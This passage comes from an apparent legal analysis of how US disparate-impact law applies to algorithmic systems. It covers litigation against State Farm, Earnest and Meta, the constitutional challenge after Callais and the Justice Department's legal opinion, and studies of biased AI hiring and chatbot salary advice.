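State Farm also invoked the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which stops general federal statutes from overriding or disrupting state insurance regulation. Kendall saw no conflict, because Illinois also bans racial discrimination by insurers and the case did not appear to require her to judge whether State Farm's prices matched its risks. She left open whether later developments could change this. The same defence would be stronger against a challenge to an algorithm that sets premiums.

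The case against State Farm slowed down once the plaintiffs had to identify the algorithms. In February 2024, Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani wrote that neither he nor the plaintiffs knew whether the tools existed, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure". He told the parties to identify the tools first and postponed the exchange of class-wide claims data. The plaintiffs had subpoenaed seven other companies, including the software firms Salesforce and Duck Creek, but another magistrate judge put those subpoenas on hold. In January 2025, the court granted State Farm a protective order and refused to compel the discovery the plaintiffs wanted. Discovery was still ongoing in February 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*.

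State Farm denies the allegations. The plaintiffs' lawyer has said the class could include thousands of people in six states, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI's Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag* (2025).

Mahon Scoles (2026), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, argues that the main obstacle in housing cases over AI is gathering enough facts for a complaint, and that the ordinary discovery rules work well after that. This is hard to reconcile with *Huskey*, where the plaintiffs met the pleading standard with a survey and a comparison between neighbours, then spent more than two years on discovery that began with establishing what they were suing over. Her argument fits *SafeRent* and *CoreLogic* better, because the product was known in those cases.

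A different suit against State Farm got further. Connectors Realty Group alleges that the insurer presumes fraud in claims from Black-majority zip codes in Illinois. In August 2024, a judge refused to rule for State Farm before trial, citing testimony in the record, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Loses Bid to End Insured's Discrimination Claims* (2024).

### The Earnest settlement

A state attorney general can demand a company's records before suing it. In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, after an investigation identified a particular variable in its underwriting model.

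The variable was the cohort default rate, the share of a school's former students who default on federal loans within a set period. Earnest used it to help score people applying to refinance their student loans. Campbell alleged that using the rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be denied or offered worse terms. She also alleged that Earnest had automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders, and had failed to test its models for disparate impact. The settlement requires Earnest to set up a system for overseeing its models, including regular fair-lending tests.

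Suppose two applicants both earn $70,000 and have never missed a payment, but the default rate is 3 percent at one applicant's college and 12 percent at the other's. A credit model that uses this rate gives the second applicant a lower score because more of that college's former students defaulted. The rate can also act as a proxy for race, because Black students are more likely to attend colleges whose students have little family wealth to help them repay loans.

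Most elements of a disparate impact claim would have been comparatively easy to prove here. The lender used the disputed input in its own model, so it could not have blamed a vendor, and an expert could have rescored past applicants without that input. The dispute would have been over whether the practice was justified. Earnest could have argued that default rates predict repayment, and Campbell could have replied that they add little once a lender knows the applicant's own income and payment history. The settlement did not resolve this question, which matters to any lender that uses information about schools.

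Campbell relied on state consumer protection law as well as federal credit law. Other states might follow that approach now that the CFPB has removed the effects test from Regulation B, though a court could still decide that a consumer protection statute does not cover unintended disparities.

### Meta's advertising system

Advertising can produce a disparity before anyone applies. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an eligible audience, and Meta's delivery system then predicts which members are most likely to respond and runs an auction for each opportunity to show them an ad. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job ads with identical targeting to see who would be shown them. The audience for their lumber job ads was 72 percent white and 90 percent male, while the audience for their supermarket cashier ads was 85 percent female.

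In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement the same day. The department alleged that Meta intentionally discriminated by letting advertisers use protected traits to choose who could see housing ads, and that its ad delivery system had a disparate impact. Meta agreed to pay $115,054, the largest civil penalty the Act allowed. It also agreed to retire a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to change how it delivered housing ads.

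The result was the Variance Reduction System. Once enough people have seen a housing ad, the system compares their makeup by sex and estimated race with that of the eligible audience. If the two differ, it adjusts the ad's bids in later auctions to narrow the gap. Meta estimates race from surnames and locations, using a version of the method described earlier, and adds statistical noise to protect privacy.

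If women make up 50 percent of the eligible audience and receive 58 percent of an ad's views, the variance is 8 percentage points. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10 points for 91.7 percent of covered housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81 percent when measured by race. An outside reviewer checked compliance, and court supervision was due to last until June 27, 2026.

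Imana and colleagues (2025) tested the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. It reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget exposed fewer people to an ad. The settlement counts views instead of people, and it allows Meta to close a gap by showing an ad less to the favoured group. If 1,000 men and 600 women would have seen an ad, Meta could meet the target by showing it to 600 of each, which would help no additional women. They also tested a simpler method that reduced variance while reaching more people at a lower cost, so the higher cost and smaller audience were avoidable.

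Meta later extended the system to job and credit ads, but not to college ads. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in the District of Columbia's Superior Court. It alleges that Meta's ad delivery system disproportionately steers for-profit college ads to Black users and public university ads to white users. The group sued under local law, including the District's Human Rights Act, which covers discriminatory effects.

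The allegation draws on *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann. They ran pairs of ads, one for a for-profit college and one for a comparable public university, with the same budget and a racially balanced target audience. Black users made up a larger share of the people shown the for-profit ads. Because the ads were paired, differences in who was online or what the advertiser requested can't explain the result. This makes the study unusually good evidence of causation for one done without access to the model. In July 2025, a judge refused to dismiss the case.

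### The record so far

Counting *Workday*, these cases have produced one judgment on liability, and the defendant won it.

| Case | Latest major step | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| *SafeRent* | Settled in 2024 after surviving dismissal | Agreement |
| *CoreLogic* | Vendor won at trial in 2023 and on appeal in 2026 | Causation |
| *Huskey* | Partly survived dismissal in 2023; in discovery in February 2026 | Undecided |
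| Earnest | Settled in 2025 after a state investigation | Agreement |
| *United States v. Meta* | Settled in 2022 on the day of filing | Agreement |
| *Equal Rights Center v. Meta* | Survived dismissal in 2025 | Undecided |
| *Workday* | Certification hearing set for March 2027 | Undecided |

In all five contested lawsuits, at least part of the case survived a motion to dismiss. This record makes suing over an AI system look easier than it is, because people who cannot find out what rejected them rarely file a complaint, and weak cases that fail early attract little attention. None of the five arose in the Fifth Circuit, whose approach to causation would have made *SafeRent* much harder to bring.

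None of these cases has yet required a defendant to prove that its system was necessary or a plaintiff to prove that a better one was available. Both sides have reasons to settle before that point. If a vendor loses at trial, applicants to all its other customers can cite the ruling, so paying $2.275 million and changing a product may cost less. Plaintiffs face years of expert fees and the risk of an appeal that hurts later claimants, as the one in *CoreLogic* did. In housing cases, they also risk Supreme Court review. Mahon Scoles expects that the Court would significantly narrow the claim if it resolved the circuits' disagreement over causation.

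A settlement can still help later plaintiffs. The Equal Rights Center could point to the Variance Reduction System as a less discriminatory way to deliver college ads, since Meta already uses it for housing, job and credit ads. Meta could answer that the system makes ads more expensive. The 2022 settlement does not help a judge decide whether that added cost justifies refusing to use the system for college ads, because Meta agreed to build it without a court ruling on the question.

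## Whether liability for effects is constitutional

A defendant that took one of these cases to the Supreme Court could also argue that the Constitution forbids liability for effects, at least for race. The Equal Protection Clause generally forbids states to treat people differently by race, and the Court finds a matching rule for the federal government in the Fifth Amendment. Neither rule binds a private firm such as the logistics company, so the argument is about what Congress may do. If a statute exposes employers to liability for racial gaps, they may close the gaps by deciding partly by race who advances, and a government may not push others into discrimination that it could not practise itself.

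### *Ricci* and the pressure to decide by race

Critics of disparate impact usually start with *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, held promotion exams for its firefighters. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates, for an impact ratio of 0.54. The city had eight vacancies, and the ten candidates eligible to fill them were all white. Fearing a disparate impact suit, the city threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued the city for disparate treatment.

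The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that the city had acted because of race, and that an employer may act on that basis to avoid impact liability only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. A low impact ratio does not meet that test because it establishes only the prima facie case. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative, and the Court found neither. If the logistics company discarded its rankings halfway through hiring because of its own ratio of 0.60, applicants who lost their interviews could make the same claim.

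The majority decided the case under Title VII and did not resolve the constitutional question. Justice Scalia wrote separately that the Court had only postponed it. He argued that the impact provisions require employers to examine the racial results of their policies and act on those results. He suggested that the law might be upheld as an evidentiary tool to "smoke out" hidden intent, but he doubted that the provisions work that way, because they give no defence to an employer that acted in good faith.

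In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Court kept disparate-impact claims but limited them. It warned that liability based on a statistical disparity alone would raise serious constitutional questions and might lead defendants to adopt quotas. It therefore required plaintiffs to show robust causality and gave defendants leeway to justify their policies. The majority also wrote that housing authorities may pursue diversity with race-neutral tools, and that mere awareness of race does not invalidate such an effort.

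In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court struck down admissions programmes that considered each applicant's race. It did not rule on disparate impact, so the case bears only indirectly on the question. But the Court recognised only two interests that had justified race-based government action in its earlier cases: preventing serious danger in prisons, and remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. Reducing racial disparities in general is not one of them. If impact liability does compel employers to decide by race, the government would have great difficulty defending it.

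### *Louisiana v. Callais*

The Court came closer to the question in a voting case. In 2022, a federal judge held that Louisiana's congressional map probably violated section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, because only one of its six districts had a Black majority although about a third of the state's population is Black. The legislature drew a second such district, and other voters sued, alleging that the legislature had sorted people by race. On April 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices agreed with them in *Louisiana v. Callais*.

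The state's defence depended on whether section 2 had required the second district. In *Mobile v. Bolden* (1980), the Court had limited section 2 to intentional discrimination. Congress responded in 1982 by amending the section to cover any practice that "results in" people's votes being denied or weakened because of race. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, read the amended text to impose liability only when the circumstances create "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred".

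Plaintiffs do not have to prove intent outright, but they have to rule out innocent explanations, usually with alternative maps. These maps must now meet all of the state's legitimate goals, including partisan ones, just as well as the state's own map does, and plaintiffs may not use race as a criterion in drawing them. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that the majority had turned an effects test back into the intent test that Congress rejected in 1982.

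The parallel with Title VII is close. Congress amended both statutes to undo Supreme Court decisions that favoured defendants, and both disclaim any requirement of proportional results. The majority also reasoned that because computers can now generate millions of maps, plaintiffs with a good case can easily find one that meets every goal. An employer could make the same argument about experts who train thousands of models.

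But part of the reasoning in *Callais* does not apply to private employers. The majority relied on Congress's power to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which prohibits only intentional discrimination in voting, and held that a ban on "mere disparate impact" would not enforce it. Title VII covers private employers under Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce, which is not limited to intentional discrimination. State agencies have a better argument against liability for effects, because Congress can let individuals sue a state for back pay only under its power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment.

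The statutes' wording and remedies also differ. The test in section 2 is whether a group has "less opportunity than other members of the electorate", and the majority concluded that this comparison permitted its reading. Title VII sets out what each side must prove, and none of the steps mentions intent. Louisiana responded to the section 2 ruling by drawing a district with a chosen racial majority. An employer can comply with Title VII by validating a test or replacing it, without sorting anyone by race.

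### The Office of Legal Counsel's three limits

In February 2026, the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the agency interpreted them. On June 9, six weeks after *Callais*, the Office answered that they were not. It reinterpreted the statute rather than declaring it void, relying on the principle that courts should avoid a reading that raises serious constitutional problems if the text fairly allows another. Under the Office's reading, a disparate impact matters only as evidence that the employer probably discriminated on purpose.

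This would probably end the case against the logistics company, because its vendor left race out of the data and nobody at either firm wanted the gap. Applicants would need evidence of intent, such as an email about the racial makeup of nearby neighbourhoods. A disparity that arose accidentally from the training data would be lawful, however large.

The Office then set three limits on the claim and called each essential. Under the first, an employer could defend a practice by showing only that it is "rational, convenient, or helpful for serving a valid business purpose". The logistics company could point out that people who live nearby stay longer and that turnover is expensive. It would not need a validation study, and applicants would gain little by proving that its supervisors' ratings were biased. The Office also presumes that aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are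 job-related, although the Supreme Court held both kinds of requirement unlawful in *Griggs*.

On causation, applicants would have to allege facts in their complaint showing that the ranking itself, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices, produced the gap. The logistics company's applicants do not know that the system uses distance. If they found out, the company could blame segregated housing, a defence that would already have a good chance in the Fifth Circuit. Many complaints would fail before the plaintiffs could ask for any records.

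The third limit is the strict reading of "equally effective" described earlier. Reducing the weight on distance would not meet it, because slightly fewer of the people advanced would stay for a year. Asking applicants which shifts they can work might predict turnover better, but collecting and checking the answers costs money. The applicants' case would be strongest if the vendor offered a free update with the same accuracy and a smaller gap, and the company turned it down without a good reason. The Office accepts that such a refusal can support an inference of intent.

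The opinion focuses on race, though Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that the same rules cover religion. The Office expressly left the age statute out of its analysis because the Constitution does not treat age as a suspect classification. A court could therefore accept the whole argument and still let the age claims in *Workday* continue. Disability claims would seem to survive for the same reason.

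Lawyers disagree about whom the opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green says it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, while the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies. By long custom, executive agencies treat the Office's legal conclusions as controlling, so the government will probably act as if the broader view is correct. Private plaintiffs can still sue under either view (Zheliabovskii, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, 2026).

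### Replies from the 1991 Act and *Griggs*

The text of the 1991 Act is the main obstacle to the Office's reading. Congress wrote the impact claim into the statute and assigned the burdens of proof, although the Office describes Congress as having "acquiesced" in *Griggs*. The same Act reserves compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination, which makes little sense if a successful impact claim is a finding of probable intent. A court can avoid a constitutional problem only by choosing a reading that the statute's words allow, and these words treat impact and intentional discrimination as separate claims.

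Congress had also considered the objection about quotas. President George H. W. Bush vetoed an earlier version of the bill in 1990 because he thought it would lead to quotas, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. The version Bush signed in 1991 kept the rule that plaintiffs must identify a particular practice. It also banned employers from adjusting test scores by race. Title VII had stated since 1964 that it does not require preferential treatment to correct a racial imbalance.

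The Office reads *Griggs* as a case about probable intent because Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced a test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts look suspicious, but the Court accepted the finding that the company had no discriminatory purpose, and wrote that Congress was concerned with "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Trial judges must follow that reasoning unless the Supreme Court abandons it.

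In *Affirming the Constitutionality of Title VII Disparate Impact Doctrine*, law professors Pauline Kim of Washington University in St. Louis and Olatunde Johnson of Columbia respond to the opinion. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that Title VII does not demand racial proportionality and that the Office offered no evidence that the statute forces employers to discriminate. In *Ricci*, a city employer responded to the threat of liability by looking at race, but one city's decision does not establish how common that response is.

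The pressure to equalize outcomes across groups is probably greatest on employers that can't afford a validation study, since equal outcomes may be their cheapest protection against liability. AI could ease that pressure by making it cheaper to find another neutral rule that works about as well, but only if employers may lawfully look for one.

Charlotte Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, defends liability for effects on practical grounds in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain, and that the test for any screening device under existing law is whether it measures what the job requires. Hill (2026) reports in *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional* that civil rights advocates fear the Office's opinion will make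 discrimination harder to prove.

State attorneys general have promised to keep enforcing civil rights laws, but the protection state law could offer applicants would depend on the grounds of any Supreme Court ruling. If the Court read Title VII narrowly to avoid the constitutional question, the disparate-impact statutes in states such as California, New Jersey and New York would stand. If it held that equal protection forbids liability for effects, those statutes would also be at risk, because the Fourteenth Amendment binds the states. A commentator at The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, thinks the constitutional question is ready for a Court whose membership has changed greatly since *Ricci*.

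### Whether a developer may use race data

Developers need to know whether reducing one legal risk creates another. The answer depends on what they do with the data.

Measuring outcomes is the safest use of racial data, because an employer that counts how many people of each race its system advances has not treated anyone differently. The Office of Legal Counsel complains that federal guidelines push employers into such studies, but it does not claim that counting is unlawful. Even the *Callais* majority, which barred plaintiffs from using race to draw alternative maps, expected them to look for maps with greater racial balance, and that requires measuring it. However, rejected Black applicants could later cite an employer's results to show that it knew about a gap, and white applicants could cite them as the motive for a change.

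Race-specific thresholds are at the other extreme. Under the 1991 Act, employers may not adjust people's scores on employment-related tests, set them different cutoffs or change their results in any other way because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Suppose the logistics company lowered the cutoff for Black applicants until both groups advanced at 27 percent. Its impact ratio would be 1.00, but it would be treating individuals differently by race, and a good motive would not be a defence. The same applies to software that rescales each group's scores before anyone sees them.

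Choosing among models by their racial effects is the disputed case. Suppose a vendor trains 1,000 versions without race data, finds 20 that are about equally accurate, and picks the one with the smallest racial gap. The same rule then applies to everyone, and changing an applicant's race would not change the score. Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many such steps are not disparate treatment at all. *Ricci* supports this view, because the Court wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven's mistake was to discard results after candidates had studied for the exam and taken it. A company that chooses its model before scoring anyone therefore has a much stronger legal position than one that swaps models after seeing who advanced.

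The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and considers even a race-neutral action to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Under the Office's own test, the logistics company has discriminated against white applicants if it accepts the vendor's free update because it narrows the gap, but refusing the update is evidence that it discriminated against Black applicants. The opinion does not resolve this conflict. To support its position, it cites a passage in *Callais* about government decisions and Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case, but neither settles what a private employer may do.

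Training with a fairness penalty carries more legal risk than choosing among finished models, because the developer uses past applicants' race to set the model's weights. It differs from a race-specific cutoff because the finished model applies one rule to everyone and does not need a new applicant's race. But if courts extended the rule on maps in *Callais* to employment, they might disregard an expert's alternative model built with such a penalty, while one built by removing distance as an input could still qualify. Kagan pointed out that the majority left unclear what it means to "use" race, and that uncertainty would affect almost any search for a fairer model.

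Employers have also lost some protection for responding to adverse impact they find in their own practices. The EEOC's 1979 guidelines on affirmative action encouraged employers to analyse their practices for adverse impact and respond, and Title VII protects employers that rely in good faith on the agency's written interpretations. Sullivan & Cromwell reported in a July 2026 post that the EEOC has rescinded its affirmative action guidance.

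The Supreme Court may soon clarify the law on neutral policies adopted with a racial motive. On October 19, 2026, it agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. The district does not consider students' race, but children at more affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher test scores to enter an admissions lottery. A parents' group alleges that the district designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino students at Asian Americans' expense. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case because Asian American students were still doing well relative to their share of applicants. The justices will consider whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a neutral policy was intentional discrimination (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*).

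The choice of comparison could decide a similar claim against the logistics company. If the company reduced the weight on distance, the number of white applicants it advanced would fall from 1,800 to 1,680. They would still make up 78 percent of those advanced, compared with 75 percent of applicants, so under the Fourth Circuit's approach they would have suffered no disproportionate harm. But if the Court lets plaintiffs compare the new policy with the old one, white applicants could point to the 120 lost interviews. They would also have to prove that the company made the change because of race, and its own fairness tests might be the evidence they need. The Maryland case involves a public school district, so a ruling in it would not automatically apply to private employers, though Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that it could affect employment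 law.

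## AI disparities that fit the claim poorly

Even if the Supreme Court leaves disparate impact intact, many AI disparities fit the claim poorly. The logistics company is a fairly easy case because one employer uses one score to turn away members of a protected group. Other systems lack an employer, a single practice, a stable rule or a protected group.

### Worse advice from general assistants

People increasingly ask chatbots what salary to request. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested whether the answer depends on the user's sex. In the larger of its two experiments, four models answered 80,000 requests about job candidates who differed only in first name and pronouns. Every model recommended higher salaries for men, by an average of $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models also gave higher priority to remote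 work and parental leave for women, and to stock options and relocation assistance for men.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus gave lower-quality answers to questions in minority dialects of English. Such disparities don't always hurt the group one might expect. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that Llama3 advised Black users to seek medical attention more often than it did white users.

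A claim over a chatbot's pay advice usually involves neither a decision nor a defendant that anti-discrimination law covers. Title VII regulates employers, employment agencies and unions, and a company is not acting as any of these when its chatbot answers a stranger's question about pay. Causation would also be hard to prove, because users can't see what the chatbot would have told someone else, and Born and colleagues did not test whether people follow the advice.

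The law has a better chance of reaching an assistant that is part of a job board. Title VII's definition of an employment agency includes businesses that regularly find job opportunities for workers. Judge Lin's 2024 order in *Workday* rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, partly because nobody alleged that it brought job listings to people's attention. An assistant that picks openings for each user does bring listings to their attention. But Workday also argued that Title VII does not allow impact claims against employment agencies, and Lin did not decide that question.

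A woman who asked for too low a salary on a chatbot's advice may instead have a claim against her employer. The Equal Pay Act of 1963 requires equal pay for equal work, whatever the employer's intent, unless the employer proves that the difference comes from a factor other than sex. Courts have disagreed about whether a male colleague's harder bargaining counts as such a factor.

### The same people rejected everywhere

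Algorithmic monoculture is the use of the same or similar algorithms by many decision-makers. It can lead to outcome homogenisation, in which the same people get bad results from all the decision-makers. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. They showed that firms sharing an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than they would if each used its own, less accurate method.

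Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, measured the effect in real decisions, using records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. The employers all used pymetrics, a vendor whose models score applicants on how they play online games. On average, the models recommended against 41.8 percent of applications. If those decisions were independent, about 3 percent of people who applied for four positions would be recommended against for all four, but 10 percent were. Among people who applied for ten, 4 percent were recommended against every time, compared with almost none if the decisions were independent.

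The researchers found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The pymetrics result may be unusually strong because the company's models reuse a person's game results for 330 days. The researchers also had no measure of applicants' ability, so some people rejected by every model may have been poor candidates for those jobs.

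Disparate impact fits this harm badly because it compares groups. Suppose five employers each advance 50 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.90, and everyone applies to all five:

| | Group A rejected by all five | Group B rejected by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent systems | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| One shared system | 50% | 55% |

Sharing a system greatly increases the number of people whom all five employers reject, but most of the increase affects both groups. Each employer's impact ratio remains 0.90, and no employer is responsible for what the other four do. The table also overstates the economic harm, because employers would still fill their vacancies with other people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) therefore examines who ultimately gets the jobs.

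When a shared model disadvantages a protected group, applicants who sue the vendor as the employers' agent can combine evidence from many employers, but they still have to compare people within each job. Across all pymetrics applications, the selection rate for Black applicants was 90 percent of the white rate. But 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data had an impact ratio below 0.80 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions, and an ordinary claim against each employer would fit those disparities well.

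Disability law offers another route because its "screen out" rule protects individuals. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* describes the case of Kyle Behm, who learned after repeated rejections that the firms all used the same hiring algorithm. The algorithm had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

### Several systems, or one system after another

Small disparities can accumulate. Suppose an advertising system, a résumé ranker and an interview scorer each pass group B at 90 percent of group A's rate. The combined ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which fails the four-fifths rule even though each stage passes it. If three different companies run the three systems, no single company used the whole process that produced the combined disparity.

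Systems that exchange information can behave less predictably. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) describes language models that discuss a case before deciding it together. In one test, each model's accuracy differed between groups by at most 0.115, but the combined system's accuracy differed by more than 0.13. Other combinations showed little bias. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that little is known about whether such exchanges generally reduce or increase bias.

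These cases lack an element of the claim, a particular practice that caused the disparity. If one employer runs models that revise their answers after reading each other's, applicants have a good argument that the parts are inseparable and that the whole process is one practice. The exception for inseparable parts probably wouldn't cover tools that run in sequence, since an expert can measure each one separately. Applicants would have to challenge the smaller difference at each stage, which is easier in courts that don't require a large disparity.

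Feedback over time raises a similar problem. Bommasani and colleagues cite research finding that long unemployment makes interviews less likely. A rejection by one employer's system can therefore create a résumé gap that another employer's system penalises a year later. The second employer can say that it did not cause the gap, and the Fifth Circuit might accept that defence.

Applicants' best response is to challenge only the latest decision. The Supreme Court wrote in *Griggs* that neutral practices cannot stand if they preserve the results of earlier discriminatory practices. It also held in *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010) that applicants can challenge each new use of a discriminatory test, even if the deadline for challenging its adoption has passed. A model's age therefore does not protect an employer that keeps using it.

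### Systems that keep changing

By the time a case reaches trial, the system that rejected the plaintiffs may no longer exist. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a new version can matter. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine models scored the letters. The evaluators favoured letters by GPT-4o-mini over those by its successor, GPT-5-mini, when they saw only the letters, but the preference reversed when they also saw the candidates' CVs.

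Chen and Xiao (2026) found in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* that screening decisions could also change when the same qualifications appeared in a different style or format. A disparity measured on one set of résumés may therefore not hold for another.

Random output is a smaller problem for a group claim than it first appears. In Pagan and colleagues' tests, repeated scores for the same application typically varied by half a point or less on a ten-point scale. Suppose an applicant's scores average 6.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the cutoff is 7. The applicant would pass about 34 percent of the time. That is arbitrary, but the random variation averages out over thousands of people. An expert can still count the recorded rejections, even though it may be impossible to reproduce a particular one.

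Personalised systems are harder to challenge. A system that learns each recruiter's preferences may apply a different rule to each recruiter's applicants, and a few dozen applicants are too few for a useful test. An expert can combine the results across recruiters, but the employer would argue, as Wal-Mart did, that it has no common practice. The applicants' best reply is that the method of personalisation is the common practice, much as the *Workday* plaintiffs argue about the training method.

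Updating a model does not remove liability for past decisions, but it complicates an order about future hiring. A defendant that stops a practice during a lawsuit generally has to show that it will not resume the practice, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). This would be difficult for a vendor that can easily restore an old model. A court could also set limits on results and require regular measurement, as the 2022 Meta settlement did, so that the order remains useful after the next update.

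### People whom no statute protects

Pagan and colleagues also found a disadvantage unrelated to any protected trait. The evaluators gave the lowest scores to letters written by two small models that applicants can run free on a laptop. In the worst pairing of writing models, about two of every 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker candidates because of the model that wrote their letters. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) had already reported that language models prefer résumés they wrote themselves.

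No discrimination statute protects people based on which chatbot they use, so applicants penalized for their choice would have to show that the disadvantaged group overlaps with a protected one. For example, if Black applicants used free models more often than white applicants with similar qualifications, a penalty for using those models could support a race discrimination claim. The employer would have trouble showing that the penalty is job-related, since an applicant's choice of chatbot reveals little about their ability to do most jobs.

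The overlap is better documented for people with career breaks. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps*, employers penalise such breaks, and the penalty for time spent on childcare is greatest for women. NYU's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* reports that early versions of Claude and ChatGPT wrongly screened out some résumés that showed parental leave.

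Evidence on whether newer systems penalise employment gaps is mixed. In *BiasLab* (2026), ten models favoured candidates with gaps when asked about them in the abstract, but that does not show how they would rank real résumés. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) examined a recruiting system whose matching step ignored gaps, although recruiters could still hold them against candidates.

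A mother rejected because of a gap in her work history can claim disparate impact by sex if the rule excludes more women than men. A man who spent two years travelling probably has no claim under Title VII. Legislatures can add protected groups, and since 2013 New York City has barred employers from rejecting people because they are unemployed. But that law protects people who are currently out of work, so it would not help an employed applicant with an old gap.

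### Whether knowledge or a close proxy proves intent

Plaintiffs who cannot use disparate impact might try to prove intentional discrimination instead, especially if a company knew about a disparity and kept the system. The main obstacle is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Personnel Administrator of Mass. v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans, over 98 percent of whom were men, absolute preference for many state jobs. Legislators knew this would exclude women, but the Court upheld the law because the legislature had acted to help veterans and not to harm women.

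*Feeney* leaves some room for plaintiffs. The Court's definition of discriminatory purpose covers a decision-maker who "selected or reaffirmed" a policy because of its harm to a group, so keeping a system for that reason can count as well as adopting it. The Court also accepted that inevitable harm can support a strong inference of intent, although other evidence defeated that inference in *Feeney*. If the logistics company learned that distance did not predict turnover at its warehouse but kept the distance rule anyway, its neutral explanation would be much weaker. Knowing about the gap would not be enough by itself to prove intent. Lin dismissed Mobley's intent claims on that ground, but she said he could seek to restore them if discovery produced evidence of intent.

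The CFPB removed the effects test from its credit rules but kept liability for deliberate proxies. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the new official commentary still covers neutral criteria that act as proxies if someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage a protected group.

Legal scholars disagree about how much further the law should go. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) treats the knowing, intentional use of a near-perfect substitute for a protected trait as disparate treatment. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) argues that a criterion inextricably linked to the trait can be enough even if nobody meant to cause harm. It distinguishes between whether an input could act as a proxy and whether a model actually uses it as one.

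American precedent supports the broader argument only for very close proxies. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that firing someone to stop a pension from vesting is not age discrimination in itself, although years of service correlate with age. Justice Stevens noted in *Feeney* that the veterans' preference disadvantaged 1,867,000 men as well as 2,954,000 women, so about 39 percent of those it hurt were men. The logistics company's distance rule is a looser proxy than years of service or veteran status, since half of the 2,400 applicants who live far from the warehouse are white.

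The intent theory is stronger when a model responds to the trait itself. Born and colleagues changed only names and pronouns, and the recommended salaries changed with them. If an employer set pay with such a model, women could argue that the employer was applying a different rule to each sex. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not use women's longer average lifespan to justify charging them more for pensions. By the same reasoning, an employer could not defend lower offers to women by showing that the model had accurately learned what women usually accept.

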